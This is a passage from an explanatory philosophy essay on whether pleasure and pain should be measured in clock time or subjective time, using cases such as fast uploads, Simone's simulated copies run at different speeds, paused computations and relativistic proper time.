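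His most important point is that this explanation doesn't support subjective time even if it succeeds. On this explanation, a fast mind's pain is worse because it fills more seconds of clock time, so our only mistake would have been about how many seconds of pain there were.

### Frames that take no time

Mogensen's limit assumes that each frame lasts for some time. Suppose instead that frames are instantaneous, with gaps between them. Even someone in agony would then spend zero clock time in pain. The pain would still count for something, and the natural way to measure it would be to count the frames. Twice as many frames would be twice as bad, with no upper limit. This fits the formula, since 1 + y/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero.

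Instantaneous frames are hard to reconcile with how brains work, because even a single neuron takes time to fire, and it isn't clear which instant of the firing would be the frame. So this reply is weak as a claim about people or flycatchers.

The example of a mind with instantaneous frames is stronger as an answer to Mogensen's argument about continuous minds, because that argument also relies on a merely possible mind. If a mind without frames shows that we can't always measure pain by counting frames, then a mind with instantaneous frames shows that we can't always measure it by clock time. Each measure works for only one of these minds, and neither gives a sensible way to compare them.

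### An upload that runs a thousand times faster

We could be more certain of a digital mind's speed, because we could look up how fast its computer was running. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an "upload", which is a person's brain scanned in fine detail and recreated as a computer program. They suppose that the upload is conscious and runs 1,000 times as fast as the original brain. Through a camera, it would see the world slowed down by a factor of 1,000, so one second on the clock would be about 17 minutes for the upload. If someone dropped a coffee mug, the upload could finish the morning paper and send a few emails before the mug hit the floor.

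They distinguish this from the way time can seem to slow down for people. Someone on a stimulant may have racing thoughts, but basic brain processes probably still run at about normal speed. The person has more thoughts and spends less subjective time on each. In the upload, everything speeds up together, so the example avoids the main difficulty with the driver in the skid, whose pain may not have sped up along with their thoughts.

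Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what should happen if this upload commits a crime and is sentenced to four years in prison. Four years of clock time would be 4,000 years for the upload, while four subjective years would pass in about 35 hours. A judge's choice might depend on the purpose of the sentence. 4,000 years seems monstrous if the punishment is meant to fit the crime, but 35 hours does very little to protect the public, because everyone else lives by the clock. So the case for using subjective time is stronger when a sentence is meant to punish than when it is meant to keep the public safe.

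They also ask whether we should relieve a fast mind's pain before a person's. Suppose the upload and a human patient are in equal pain, and a doctor needs one minute to treat each of them. Treating the upload first makes the human wait one minute, while treating the human first makes the upload wait 1,000 subjective minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The upload's wait is 1,000 times as bad if we count subjective moments, but if we count clock time, the two waits are equally bad and it doesn't matter whom the doctor treats first.

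This assumes that the upload's pain will last until the doctor stops it. If the upload has something like a headache that wears off after an hour of experience, the headache will be gone in 3.6 seconds, before the doctor can act. A fast mind has the more urgent claim only when the length of its pain depends on something that happens at the world's speed, such as the arrival of help.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky offer a principle that would settle these questions in favour of subjective time wherever the length of an experience matters in its own right, though they say they are not arguing for it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively turn the idea into a formula, in which subjective duration is clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. This is the same as multiplying reward by running speed before adding it up. They also tentatively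 suggest that a program produces the same experience when it runs in half the time.

### Speed as a claim on resources

If subjective time is the right measure, a digital mind could buy more life in a way that people can't. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than any human could. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should sacrifice themselves to it.

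Speed is one of several ways a digital mind might become a super-beneficiary. Computer chips cycle millions of times as fast as neurons can fire. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands, and perhaps millions, of times as fast as people if they had enough hardware.

At first, running a mind twice as fast would cost about twice as much, but each further increase would be more expensive as the technology approached its limits. Suppose it costs $1,000 a year to run a mind at human speed, and that costs rise in proportion up to a thousand times that speed. With a million dollars, the mind could live through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. A person might use the same money to buy better medical care, but could not buy anything like 1,000 extra years. A government that wanted to create as much well-being as possible by giving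 the money away should give it to the digital mind, provided the mind's life was pleasant.

The same money could instead pay for 1,000 copies of the mind at ordinary speed. The total reward would be the same, but most of it would go to copies that didn't exist before. Some people think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists anyway, so they see no benefit in creating extra happy minds. Speeding up an existing mind does benefit someone who exists anyway, so they have a reason to count that as an improvement.

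Someone who measures welfare in clock time can reject this argument. On that view, a fast mind gets one year of well-being per calendar year, like everyone else, so a digital mind that valued its own pleasure this way would not pay for a faster computer.

Shulman and Bostrom say little in defence of subjective time. They write that it *seems* to be the right measure of what a mind gains from a longer life, and cite the chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which states the principle without arguing for it. Mogensen notes that they rely on an intuition, which he rejects. He also thinks the limit on frame rates gives some reason to doubt that pain in a mind running a million times as fast would be a million times as bad.

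However, counting by the clock doesn't remove the wider problem, because speed strengthens digital minds' claims to resources but isn't the only basis for them. In another of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life even if every mind runs at human speed. Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure than people can, or suffer less. People who aren't utilitarians face the problem too, since most views allow that a government should give some priority to those who would benefit most from its help.

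### Measuring digital minds in human units

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, about how much welfare digital minds could have in the near future. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and its "welfare capacity" as its capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally in itself. They used a typical human's welfare capacity as the unit, and participants considered only digital minds with at least roughly that capacity.

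The participants estimated how long after the creation of the first digital mind all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of a given number of people. They had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Welfare capacity equal to | Median estimate | Mean estimate, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
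| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few people expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already think digital minds are likely or important. The medians are also conditional on an early start, and participants' median estimate of the chance that any digital mind would exist by 2040 was only 40%.

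The survey did not specify whether to measure experience by clock time or subjective time, which could greatly change the answers. If digital minds run 1,000 times as fast as people, a million of them match a billion humans in subjective time, but it takes a billion to match them in clock time. Some participants gave the possibility that digital minds might have many more experiences per second as a reason to expect rapid growth. One objection was that if welfare depends on objective duration, faster experience won't raise a digital mind's welfare capacity at all.

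Caviola and Saad also asked what share of digital minds' welfare would come from super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind. For this question, they defined super-beneficiaries as minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Some respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds so quickly or would have a commercial reason to. Others thought that welfare might grow more slowly than computing power, or that "1,000 times a human's capacity" might not mean anything. But if welfare is measured in subjective time, a digital mind with human feelings could pass the threshold just by running 1,001 times as fast as a person. A low answer might therefore reflect doubts about the technology or a preference for clock time, and the percentages don't show which.

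Participants also raised more basic objections to the measure. A person's capacity for welfare presumably depends on the best and worst they could ever feel, and we don't know those limits. We could use the intensity of ordinary experiences instead, but then we would have to decide which circumstances count as ordinary. We may not be able to compare human welfare with that of a very different kind of mind, or to add up the capacities of separate individuals. It is also unclear where one digital mind ends and another begins. Caviola and Saad list an objection even if only one participant raised it, so the list doesn't show how many participants held each one.

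One objection, which matters especially for fast minds, is that the survey question could refer either to the welfare capacity that exists at a particular time or to the total that has built up since the first digital mind. The wording, "at a given time", suggests the former. But at any single instant, a fast mind in pain may feel no worse than a slow mind with the same pain. Its speed makes a difference only over a period of time, because it experiences more moments in that period. To count a fast mind as more than one human because of its speed, participants would have had to think of welfare capacity as a rate, like litres per minute, and then decide whether to use the human's minutes or the digital mind's.

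## The same life simulated at different speeds

A fast mind usually has more experiences in an hour than a slow one, so it is hard to tell whether its speed matters in itself. Mogensen discusses a case in which the experiences stay the same and only the time they take changes.

### Simone and her copies

When Simone is born, someone scatters tiny probes through her nervous system. For the rest of her life they record everything her nerve cells do, down to the molecules. After her death, people use the recordings to build a digital simulation of her brain's activity from birth to death. They run it several times on hardware set to different speeds. Some runs finish in less than an hour and others take decades.

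Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that a computer doing what a brain does would be conscious. Each run then creates a new person with exactly the experiences Simone had. He considers only the part of a copy's welfare that depends on how her life feels, leaving aside questions such as whether her friends are real.

Suppose Simone lived for 80 years and her reward averaged +1 an hour. If we add up reward by clock time, her life totals about 700,000. A simulation of the same life that takes one hour totals 1, and one at half speed, which takes 160 years, totals 1.4 million. If we add up reward over the moments of her life instead, all three totals are the same.

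Many people find it obvious that the three lives are equally good for the person living them, because each life feels the same from the inside and no copy can tell how fast her computer is running. They infer that what matters must be subjective time rather than clock time.

The first step of the inference is that all the copies have equal welfare, and the second is that subjective time best explains why. Mogensen grants the second step and attacks the first, but the second is also open to doubt. The lives might be equally good because the same things happen in them, without any kind of duration mattering in itself. In a working-paper version of the article, Mogensen gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor subjective time is fundamentally important.

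### Twenty steps at any speed

In *Sentience and clock speed*, Brian Tomasik (2011), who writes about the ethics of suffering, began an online discussion of whether a mind's speed affects how much its feelings matter. He started from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of an uploaded mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a brain. Five months later, Pablo Stafforini replied that hedonistic utilitarians should care only about which computation a computer carries out, not how quickly. A faster computer would produce the same amount of pain in less time.

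Tomasik agreed. He wrote that if a program for happiness takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed. One reason, which he had given earlier in the discussion, is that time matters only because of what a brain can do in it. This also implies that an hour counts for more in a brain that runs twice as fast, because that brain can do twice as much in the hour.

He counts only the processing that makes someone aware of their own emotions as good or bad, which is probably a small part of what a brain does. Doubling the unconscious processing in one of Simone's copies would not make her any happier.

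Another contributor, DanielLC, argued that under special relativity, an artificial mind might run faster than a human according to one observer and slower according to another. If clock time matters, the total seems to depend on whose clock we use, whereas all observers agree on the amount of subjective time. This argument fails against Mogensen, who measures clock time with a clock that the subject carries, so all observers get the same total.

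Vacchablogga argues from the principle that two experiences have equal intrinsic value if they feel exactly the same to have. On this view, a pain is bad only because of how it feels. If Simone's toothache feels exactly the same to her in a fast run and a slow one, it is equally bad in both.

Vacchablogga also tries to explain why the longer pain can still seem worse. We can describe a five-minute pain as five one-minute pains in a row, or as 300 one-second pains. A ten-minute pain then seems to be more pain, and therefore worse. But more pain is worse only if everything else is equal. Here the rate of subjective time differs, and the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

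That seems right, but the principle has a similar problem. Someone who counts clock time can accept that only what an experience is like matters, and add that a slow toothache feels the same but lasts longer. The principle settles Simone's case only if what a whole experience is like doesn't include how long it lasts by the clock.

### Which moments should we compare?

We could make the argument more precise by saying that Simone's copies have equal welfare because their experiences are subjectively indistinguishable. Mogensen explains that the experiences must be indistinguishable throughout. Someone in the last minute of a six-minute pain might be unable to tell her experience from a one-minute pain with false memories of five earlier minutes, even though the one-minute pain is clearly not as bad. During the first five minutes, though, she could probably tell them apart easily.

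He therefore requires a match at every point. Two experiences are subjectively indistinguishable if the subject of either one can't tell at any point, from how things feel to her then, which of the two she is having. To apply this test, we have to decide which points in the two experiences correspond.

One option is to pair moments that come the same number of seconds after the start. Half an hour into the one-hour run, Simone's copy is 40 years old, while half an hour into a run at normal speed, the copy is a newborn. Their experiences are different, so the two lives fail the test. Someone who believes in subjective time will object that this pairing assumes clock time is what matters.

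The other option is to pair moments at the same stage of Simone's life, such as her first day at school in both runs. The lives then match perfectly. Mogensen replies that this pairing assumes subjective time is what matters, so neither side can use its own pairing as neutral evidence.

A third proposal, meant to avoid taking sides, counts two experiences as indistinguishable if their moments can be paired one-to-one so that the subject can't tell the moments in any pair apart. Simone's copies pass this test, but Mogensen argues that a short pain and a longer one can pass it too, even when the longer one is plainly worse.

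He imagines a mind that comes into existence, feels a constant pain for one second, and then ceases to exist. Its memory reaches back only a few milliseconds, just far enough for it to experience a brief present. A second mind has exactly the same pain at every moment, but for two seconds. We can pair each time t in the first pain with the time f(t) = 2t in the second:

| Time in the one-second pain | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
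|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching time in the two-second pain | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The pairing keeps the moments in order and covers every moment of both pains. Every moment of both pains feels the same, so neither mind could tell any of its moments from the matching one. The two pains are therefore indistinguishable by this test, yet the second seems clearly worse because it lasts twice as long. If it is worse, indistinguishable experiences can differ in value, and Simone's copies may have different amounts of welfare even though none of them can tell.

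### Does the two-second pain settle it?

In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen summarizes his paper for the Effective Altruism Forum and answers readers' comments. One reader compared his test to the obviously bad rule that two ranges of numbers are indistinguishable if their members can be paired one to one. By that rule, the range from 0 to 1 would be the same as the range from 0 to 2. The reader suspected that Mogensen's test seems plausible only because people make the same mistake about experiences.

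Mogensen replied that his test is stricter, because the moments in each pair must also be indistinguishable to the subject. This matters for most experiences. Simone's life changes constantly, so only a pairing that respects the stages of her life will match it moment by moment. In a perfectly uniform pain, however, any moment matches any other, so the extra requirement rules out no pairings and the test is no stricter than the bad rule about numbers.

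The example also depends on time being continuous for the mind in pain. Simone's copies run on a computer, which works in separate steps. Suppose a uniform pain takes a billion steps and lasts one second. Two seconds at the same speed would contain two billion steps, which can't be paired one to one with the original billion. If the computer instead runs the original billion steps at half speed, they also take two seconds, but they can still be paired one to one with the steps at full speed. So a test that pairs steps distinguishes the pain that is clearly worse from the pain that has only been slowed down.

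This gives defenders of equal welfare a way to keep their view, but they must now argue that the experiences contain the same *amount* of processing, not just that the subject can't tell them apart. Mogensen can then ask why processing is the right measure of amount, as he asked why dividing a pain into more frames should make it worse. Defenders can ask him the same about seconds. The two-second pain shows that a longer pain needs some measure of quantity, but it doesn't show which one.

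*Draft amnesty week response to Mogenson on subjective time* considers avoiding comparisons between moments altogether. We could imagine living each life from beginning to end, knowing how long it would take by the clock, and ask which we would want. People still tend to go by subjective time, but this doesn't explain why they are right to. Someone's choice is a guide to their welfare only if it is prudent, so we would first need to know why it is prudent to care about subjective time.

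### The same computation

Stafforini's argument relies on the fact that every run carries out the same computation, not on what Simone's copies can tell. Mogensen's version begins with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. The model describes a computation as a series of states, each of which determines the next. It specifies the order of the states, but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is a computation of this kind, how long the computation takes seems irrelevant to what the mind is like, and therefore to how well its life goes.

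Mogensen thinks this argument mistakes a known limitation of the model for a fact about the mind. Some cognitive scientists reject computational theories of the mind because Turing machines leave out time. Defenders usually answer that a theory can add facts about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Both sides therefore accept that a complete theory must account for time. Since experience takes place in time, Mogensen concludes that a model without time is probably incomplete, and that we can't infer that speed doesn't matter just because the model omits it.

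A musical score without tempo markings gives the order of the notes and their relative lengths, but we can't conclude from the missing markings that tempo makes no difference to the music. If the performance and the listener slowed down by the same factor, the listener would hear no change. Simone's case resembles this one, and the missing markings don't show whether tempo matters in it.

One theory of perception that would challenge the example holds that an experience can represent something as lasting a certain time only if the experience lasts that long too. When the original Simone heard a one-second note, her experience would also have lasted a second. A copy running 1,000 times as fast could not have the same experience, because hers would last only a thousandth of a second. Mogensen calls the theory controversial and doesn't rely on it. Someone could also hold that experience represents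 only relative lengths, such as one note lasting twice as long as another, which are the same at every speed.

A commenter named Michael, replying to Mogensen online, tried to defend the argument without relying on any theory of computation. He imagined two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed. In the faster brain, signals travel twice as fast and the time between a neuron's firings is half as long. He thought any plausible theory should give the two brains' experiences the same value.

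Mogensen answered that the same objection applies to any theory that lists mental states in order and leaves out how long they last. Michael then asked what such a theory fails to explain about consciousness. Mogensen replied only that experience unfolds in time, which he thinks a theory of consciousness must explain even if clock time has no ethical importance. He also said that he was rejecting one argument that the two brains' experiences have equal value, not trying to show that their value differs.

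People who are already confident that Simone's copies have equal welfare can remain so even if the argument from Turing machines fails, because their judgment about the two brains doesn't come from studying Turing machines. But they can't use that judgment to persuade someone who doesn't share it.

Another commenter, Vasco, defended the computational argument in the comments on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. He suggested that time comes in tiny units and that an experience is a sequence of states, one for each unit. On this view, we can't speed up a sequence of states any more than we can speed up the whole numbers, so the same experience could never have two different durations. Mogensen replied that a step in a computation may last for many of these units, so a slower computer could spread the same steps over more of them.

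Vasco's own example ends up supporting clock time. He valued a conscious state at 1 and an unconscious one at 0, and started with the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, which totals 2. To run it at half speed, he repeated each state, giving 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which totals 4. Running a happy experience at half speed therefore doubles its value, as someone who counts clock time would expect. Stafforini denied that slowing an experience down has this effect.

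### The wait between steps

In another reply in the same thread, a commenter noted that lowering a processor's clock speed makes it wait longer before sending the next signals, but the signals themselves travel just as fast. The commenter compared this wait to a period of unconsciousness, which does not make a pain worse if everything else stays the same.

Suppose a toothache lasts a billion steps for one of Simone's copies, and the signals in each step take one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) to finish. The processor can start a new step every 2 nanoseconds or every 2,000.

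| | A step every 2 nanoseconds | A step every 2,000 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Time from start to finish | 2 seconds | About 33 minutes |
| Time in which signals are moving | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total at −1 a second, if the pain continues during the waits | −2 | −2,000 |
| Total at −1 a second, if she feels nothing during the waits | −1 | −1 |

If she feels nothing during the waits, the slow toothache is no worse than the fast one even if pain is measured in clock time. Someone who measures it that way can therefore agree with Stafforini about this case. Mogensen briefly allows for this in a note, saying that gaps in consciousness might undermine the assumption that the copies' pleasures and pains last for different amounts of clock time.

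Experience might instead continue while the processor waits, since its memory still stores the state from the last step. Mogensen compared human experience to a screen that holds one picture until the next replaces it, and a computer's experience might work the same way. We don't know whether a conscious computer would feel anything while only storing a state.

The reply also works only for simulations slowed by longer waits. Engineers could instead build a computer from slower parts, in which signals take 1,000 times as long. The signals would then move for about 17 minutes during the toothache instead of one second. Someone who counts only active seconds would have to say that this toothache is 1,000 times worse than one on a fast processor with long waits. It is hard to believe that the way engineers slowed the computer could matter so much, when both toothaches might take about the same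 time from start to finish and feel the same to the copy.

### A pause of a thousand years

The philosopher Derek Shiller asks what happens if we pause a computation for 1,000 years halfway through an experience. The experience might stretch across the whole pause, or the subject might feel nothing until the computer starts again. He also imagines a computer that takes one step every 1,000 years, and asks whether its experiences would come and go.

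If we pause the simulation for centuries while Simone has a toothache scored at −1 a second, the pause adds about −32 billion if her pain continues through it and zero if she feels nothing. The second answer is much easier to believe, because nothing in the computer changes during the pause, and pain in a brain seems to require activity, not just a stored pattern.

This creates a problem for anyone who thinks a slow run is worse because the pain lasts longer. Lowering a processor's clock speed is the same as adding a billion short pauses. If one pause of 1,000 years adds no pain, it is unclear why a billion pauses of about half a minute, which total the same time, should add any. A defender of clock time could say that experience continues through very short waits and stops during long ones, but would then need to explain how long a wait has to be to stop it, and why.

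*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses these questions in a survey of 14 challenges to the idea that digital systems could be conscious. It sorts the challenges into three groups by how strongly they count against that idea, and places the challenge from physical time in the weakest group. Algorithms are normally defined by their steps, not by how long the steps take, so if timing matters, consciousness depends on something the usual definition omits. But digital computers can keep time, so this wouldn't stop them from being conscious.

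Campero and colleagues cite Ritchie and Klein, who argue that in some kinds of computing, correct timing is part of the task. A program that works out how to catch a ball fails if it finishes after the ball lands. If the same is true of minds, a fast run and a slow run of Simone's life may not be the same computation, and Stafforini's argument would lose its starting premise.

Simone's copies have a good answer to this. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) gives the examples of a cook boiling a pan, a child catching a ball and a mouse running from a cat. We can't pause their bodies and brains mid-action, and if we could, the pan would boil over, the child would drop the ball and the cat would catch the mouse. But in Simone's simulation, everything that affects her brain comes from the recording. If we slow the program down, the ball she once caught slows down too, and she still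 catches it. Timing could make the runs different computations only if some absolute speed were necessary, not just the right relative timing of events.

*The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) includes, as a formal step in its argument, the claim that a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents can be as slow as we like. The paper uses this to challenge the impression that a computer's great speed helps explain how it could be conscious. The claim is about whether the agents would be conscious, so it doesn't settle how much their pleasures and pains would count at each speed.

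*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* is mainly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text one small piece at a time. Users can pause a conversation with one for as long as they like without changing what it will eventually write. In principle, an engineer could also pause it while it was computing one of those pieces. The paper suggests that if people ever use the language of consciousness for such systems, they might decide that words for how experience unfolds in time don't apply. Shiller's question about the pause would then have no answer for these systems, and neither would questions about how long their pains lasted.

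Campero and colleagues also report a puzzle of Shiller's about computers that switch back and forth between programs. Suppose one processor runs two of Simone's copies, alternating between a step of one and a step of the other. Each copy spends at least half the time waiting. If pain continues during the waits, adding the second copy makes the first one's toothache last twice as long, and so makes it twice as bad. It would be strange if this harmed her, since nothing in her program has changed. Shiller also asks whether the two streams of experience would stay separate or blend together.

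### A life that takes no time

The opposite of a very slow simulation is one that takes no time. Pruss (2024) describes an imaginary world in which particles follow the rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off and can carry out any computation. Normally each pattern on the grid produces the next one a moment later, but in this world it produces the next one beside it in space, and the effect spreads instantly to infinity. All the particles vanish by the next moment.

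If the right computation is enough for consciousness, these particles could produce a whole conscious life. The person would seem to grow up, grow old and die, but by the clock it would all happen at once. If the life is Simone's, counting moments gives it the same total as the original. Counting by the clock gives it a total of zero, and would do the same for a life of constant torture, which would then not be bad at all.

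A defender of clock time can answer this case by denying that the particles produce a life at all. Campero and colleagues compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the algorithm written across a wall. The description contains all the steps in the right order, but differences in timing and structure seem to them to make it a different process from the running algorithm. Pruss's world is harder to dismiss than the wall because each pattern causes the next. Still, someone who thinks that experience needs time can take the example as a reason to reject the computational theory rather than to stop measuring pain in seconds.

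### Slowing down a happy or a suffering simulation

How fast someone should run a conscious simulation depends on whether it will run to the end of its program or stop on a date fixed by someone outside it. The table gives the answer for each measure, and the right-hand column assumes that experience continues between steps.

| | Counting moments | Counting clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, runs to the end of its program | Speed makes no difference | Slow it down |
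| Suffering, runs to the end of its program | Speed makes no difference | Speed it up |
| Happy, stops on a fixed date | Speed it up | Speed makes no difference |
| Suffering, stops on a fixed date | Slow it down | Speed makes no difference |

The two measures never conflict over speed, because whenever a change of speed is better on one, it makes no difference on the other. Someone unsure which measure is right can therefore make any change that is better on either. If a simulation of a suffering person has to run to the end, it should run quickly. If an engineer is coming in an hour to shut it down, it should be slowed or, preferably, paused, to spare the simulated person any further steps.

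This holds even for someone who strongly favours one measure. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen puts the chance that there are morally relevant differences between species in their rate of experience at 10 to 30%, compared with Schukraft's 70%. He says his figure isn't very stable and is lower mainly because he doubts that such differences matter, not that they exist. He would also give much less weight to fast digital minds. But if he thinks there is some chance that moments are what count, he has a reason to slow down the suffering simulation before the engineer arrives.

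Suppose changing the speed only changes the length of the waits between steps. Someone who believes that nothing is felt during those waits should then follow the middle column, even if they measure pain by the clock.

The measures diverge more sharply when running a simulation faster uses more resources. Suppose each step of a happy simulation uses the same amount of electricity. Someone who counts moments will find that each unit of electricity produces the same happiness at any speed. Someone who counts clock time, and thinks experience continues between steps, will find that running the simulation at a tenth of the speed produces ten times as much happiness per unit. Running one step a day, or one a year, would produce even more. At one step a year, a simulated person would spend most of human history partway through a single instant of pleasure, and by the clock that would be as good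 for her as thousands of years of ordinary happiness. This is a good reason to doubt that clock time measures her welfare, at least if slowing her down only lengthens the gaps between steps.

Speed could also matter to a simulated person for reasons other than how her life feels. Michael notes in his exchange with Mogensen that people might want the timing of their experiences to match events in the outside world. Simone's copies have no contact with that world, but a simulated person who could phone her family would have good reason to object if someone slowed her down by a factor of 1,000. Her next four weeks would take about 77 years in the outside world, and by the end most of the people she wanted to call would be dead.

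## Choosing to have one's own life slowed down or spread out

Someone else sets the speed of Simone's simulations, but people might one day be able to choose the speed of their own lives, for example if a drug slowed the brain without changing what it went through. They would have to decide whether the same pleasures are worth more when they last longer.

### Ten minutes of Asteroids

Pruss (2020), in *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, imagines that he is enjoying the video game Asteroids when everything in the game and in his brain slows down by the same factor, so he doesn't notice. He thinks he would get the same total pleasure from the game, only over a longer time.

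He then compares five minutes of a steady, moderate pleasure with ten minutes of it, which is obviously worth about twice as much. But running the five-minute experience at half speed also makes the pleasure last ten minutes, and slowing an experience down was supposed to make no difference to its value. If the pleasure is worth +1 a minute, the slowed experience seems to be worth 5 because of what happens in it and 10 because of how long it lasts.

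*The Subject in Subjective Time* argues that it would be absurd to avoid the conflict by denying that the player's experience slows down with his brain. If a spell slowed everything a person's mind does except their experience, they would experience a conversation before it took place. In the same way, the player would experience the end of the game when he was only halfway through it.

A more natural answer is that ten slow minutes contain less of something than ten ordinary ones, but it is hard to say what that something is. The player feels the same moderate pleasure throughout both, so he seems to be enjoying himself equally at any instant.

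### What should the player count?

Pruss thinks he once hoped to solve the puzzle by supposing that physical time comes in indivisible steps. He now thinks this makes the puzzle worse. If time is continuous, five minutes and ten minutes both contain infinitely many instants, so counting instants doesn't favour either. If time comes in steps, ten minutes contains twice as many steps as five, and the player enjoys himself during all of them.

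Another possibility is that the brain has a clock, and that only the brain's states at each tick are pleasant. When the brain slows down, so does the clock, so the slow game has as many pleasant ticks as the fast one. But the process that produces a tick is presumably gradual, so each tick takes some time, and it takes longer in a slower brain. If the player feels pleasure throughout each tick, he again seems to get twice as much from the slow game.

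Suppose the clock normally ticks ten times a second and each tick lasts 20 milliseconds. The smallest steps of time, if there are any, might last about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

| | 5 minutes at normal speed | 10 minutes at half speed | 10 minutes at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of physical time | 6 × 10⁴⁵ | 12 × 10⁴⁵ | 12 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Total length of the ticks | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
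| Number of ticks | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Pruss wants the first two games to be equally good and the third to be twice as good. He gets that result only if he counts ticks and ignores their length, so he needs a reason to do that.

His solution is to deny that anyone feels pleasure or pain at an instant. He compares the brain's clock to a computer processor's, in which a voltage switches between high and low, and each drop from high to low is a tick. Each drop takes some time. On this model, a pleasure consists of one drop together with another brain state that isn't pleasant by itself. The number of pleasures in a game is the number of completed drops, however long each one takes.

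This makes a reward-moment an event, not an instant or a fixed length of time. The total is still r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, with one term for each completed drop. But pleasure has no level at each instant, so there is no curve like Edgeworth's to measure the area under.

A reward-moment of this kind also has no smaller parts with rewards of their own. If a drop stops halfway, the person has felt nothing. This hardly matters at normal speed. But if someone slowed a painful experience until each drop took a century, a person who died 99 years into the first drop would never have been in pain. That sounds strange, though it may be no stranger than the conclusion that she was in pain for 99 years while her brain did almost nothing.

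The weak point is the step from "no pleasure exists at an instant" to "a slower pleasure is worth no more". A lap of a running track can't exist at an instant either. Someone who takes twice as long to run it has still run only one lap, but she has spent twice as long running. Someone who measures pleasure by how long it lasts can accept that pleasure takes time and still hold that a slower one gives us more pleasure. Pruss shows how slowing the game could leave its value unchanged even though ten ordinary minutes are worth twice as much as five, but his reason for believing that it does is still the judgment he started with.

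The model has an awkward consequence if the clock can change speed independently of the rest of the brain. A drug that doubled the number of drops and changed nothing else would double the pleasure, although the player might see and think exactly as before.

Pruss notes that his solution will bother presentists, who believe that only the present exists. If the present is an instant, no pleasure is ever wholly present. He also thinks that people who believe the mind is separate from the brain face the same puzzle, since a separate mind could slow down too. He thinks they can give the same answer.

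The standard view in the psychology of time, as Mogensen describes it, doesn't establish what Pruss needs, though it may seem to support him. On this view, we are aware at any given point of a short stretch of time, usually less than a second long, which is how we can see that something is moving. But this concerns how much time an experience *presents* to us, and an experience could present half a second of movement and still exist at an instant.

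### Two spacecraft

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reaches a similar question from the metaphysics of time. Some philosophers believe that the present is special and moves towards the future, and their critics ask how fast it moves. "One second per second" is not an informative answer. In *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, Conitzer (2020) suggests a better answer for a version of this view on which only one person's experience is present. He tentatively measures the present's movement in "supertime", where each supersecond contains exactly one mental operation.

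Suppose an astronaut performs ten mental operations per second of ship time, and half a second passes on the ship for every second on Earth. She performs 10 × 0.5 = 5 operations per Earth second, so each supersecond takes a fifth of an Earth second. If an anaesthetic slows her to two operations per second of ship time, each supersecond takes a whole Earth second.

Conitzer thinks supertime fits our sense of time passing better than clock time does, and he supports this with two hypothetical choices. In the first, travellers on a lifelong space voyage are about to split up into two spacecraft, which will orbit different massive bodies and never communicate with each other or with Earth again. Because gravity and motion affect time, a traveller's life will be shorter in Earth time on spacecraft 1 than on spacecraft 2. But it will contain just as many interesting events, because more will happen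 per unit of Earth time.

Conitzer sees no good reason for a traveller to choose the longer life on spacecraft 2, though that might be her first reaction. If Earth could send books and films, she would receive more of them during her lifetime on spacecraft 2, but he has ruled that out.

### Proper time

The two spacecraft differ in Earth time, but the same amount of time passes for the people on board each one. Physicists call the time recorded by a clock that a person carries *proper time*. It resembles the distance along a road, because two drivers can take different roads between the same two places and their odometers will correctly show different distances.

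Suppose one twin stays on Earth while the other flies away at 80% of the speed of light, turns round and returns when ten years have passed on Earth. At a constant speed v, the traveller's proper time, which is the time her own clock measures, is the time on Earth multiplied by √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Here that is 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 years. If she had a headache for the whole trip, she had it for six years. Her hair and teeth also aged six years.

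Gravity also slows clocks. Weaker gravity makes an orbiting clock run faster than one on the ground, while its speed makes it run slower. Conitzer mentions an orbit, at a height of about half the Earth's radius, where the two effects cancel and astronauts age at the same rate as people on the surface.

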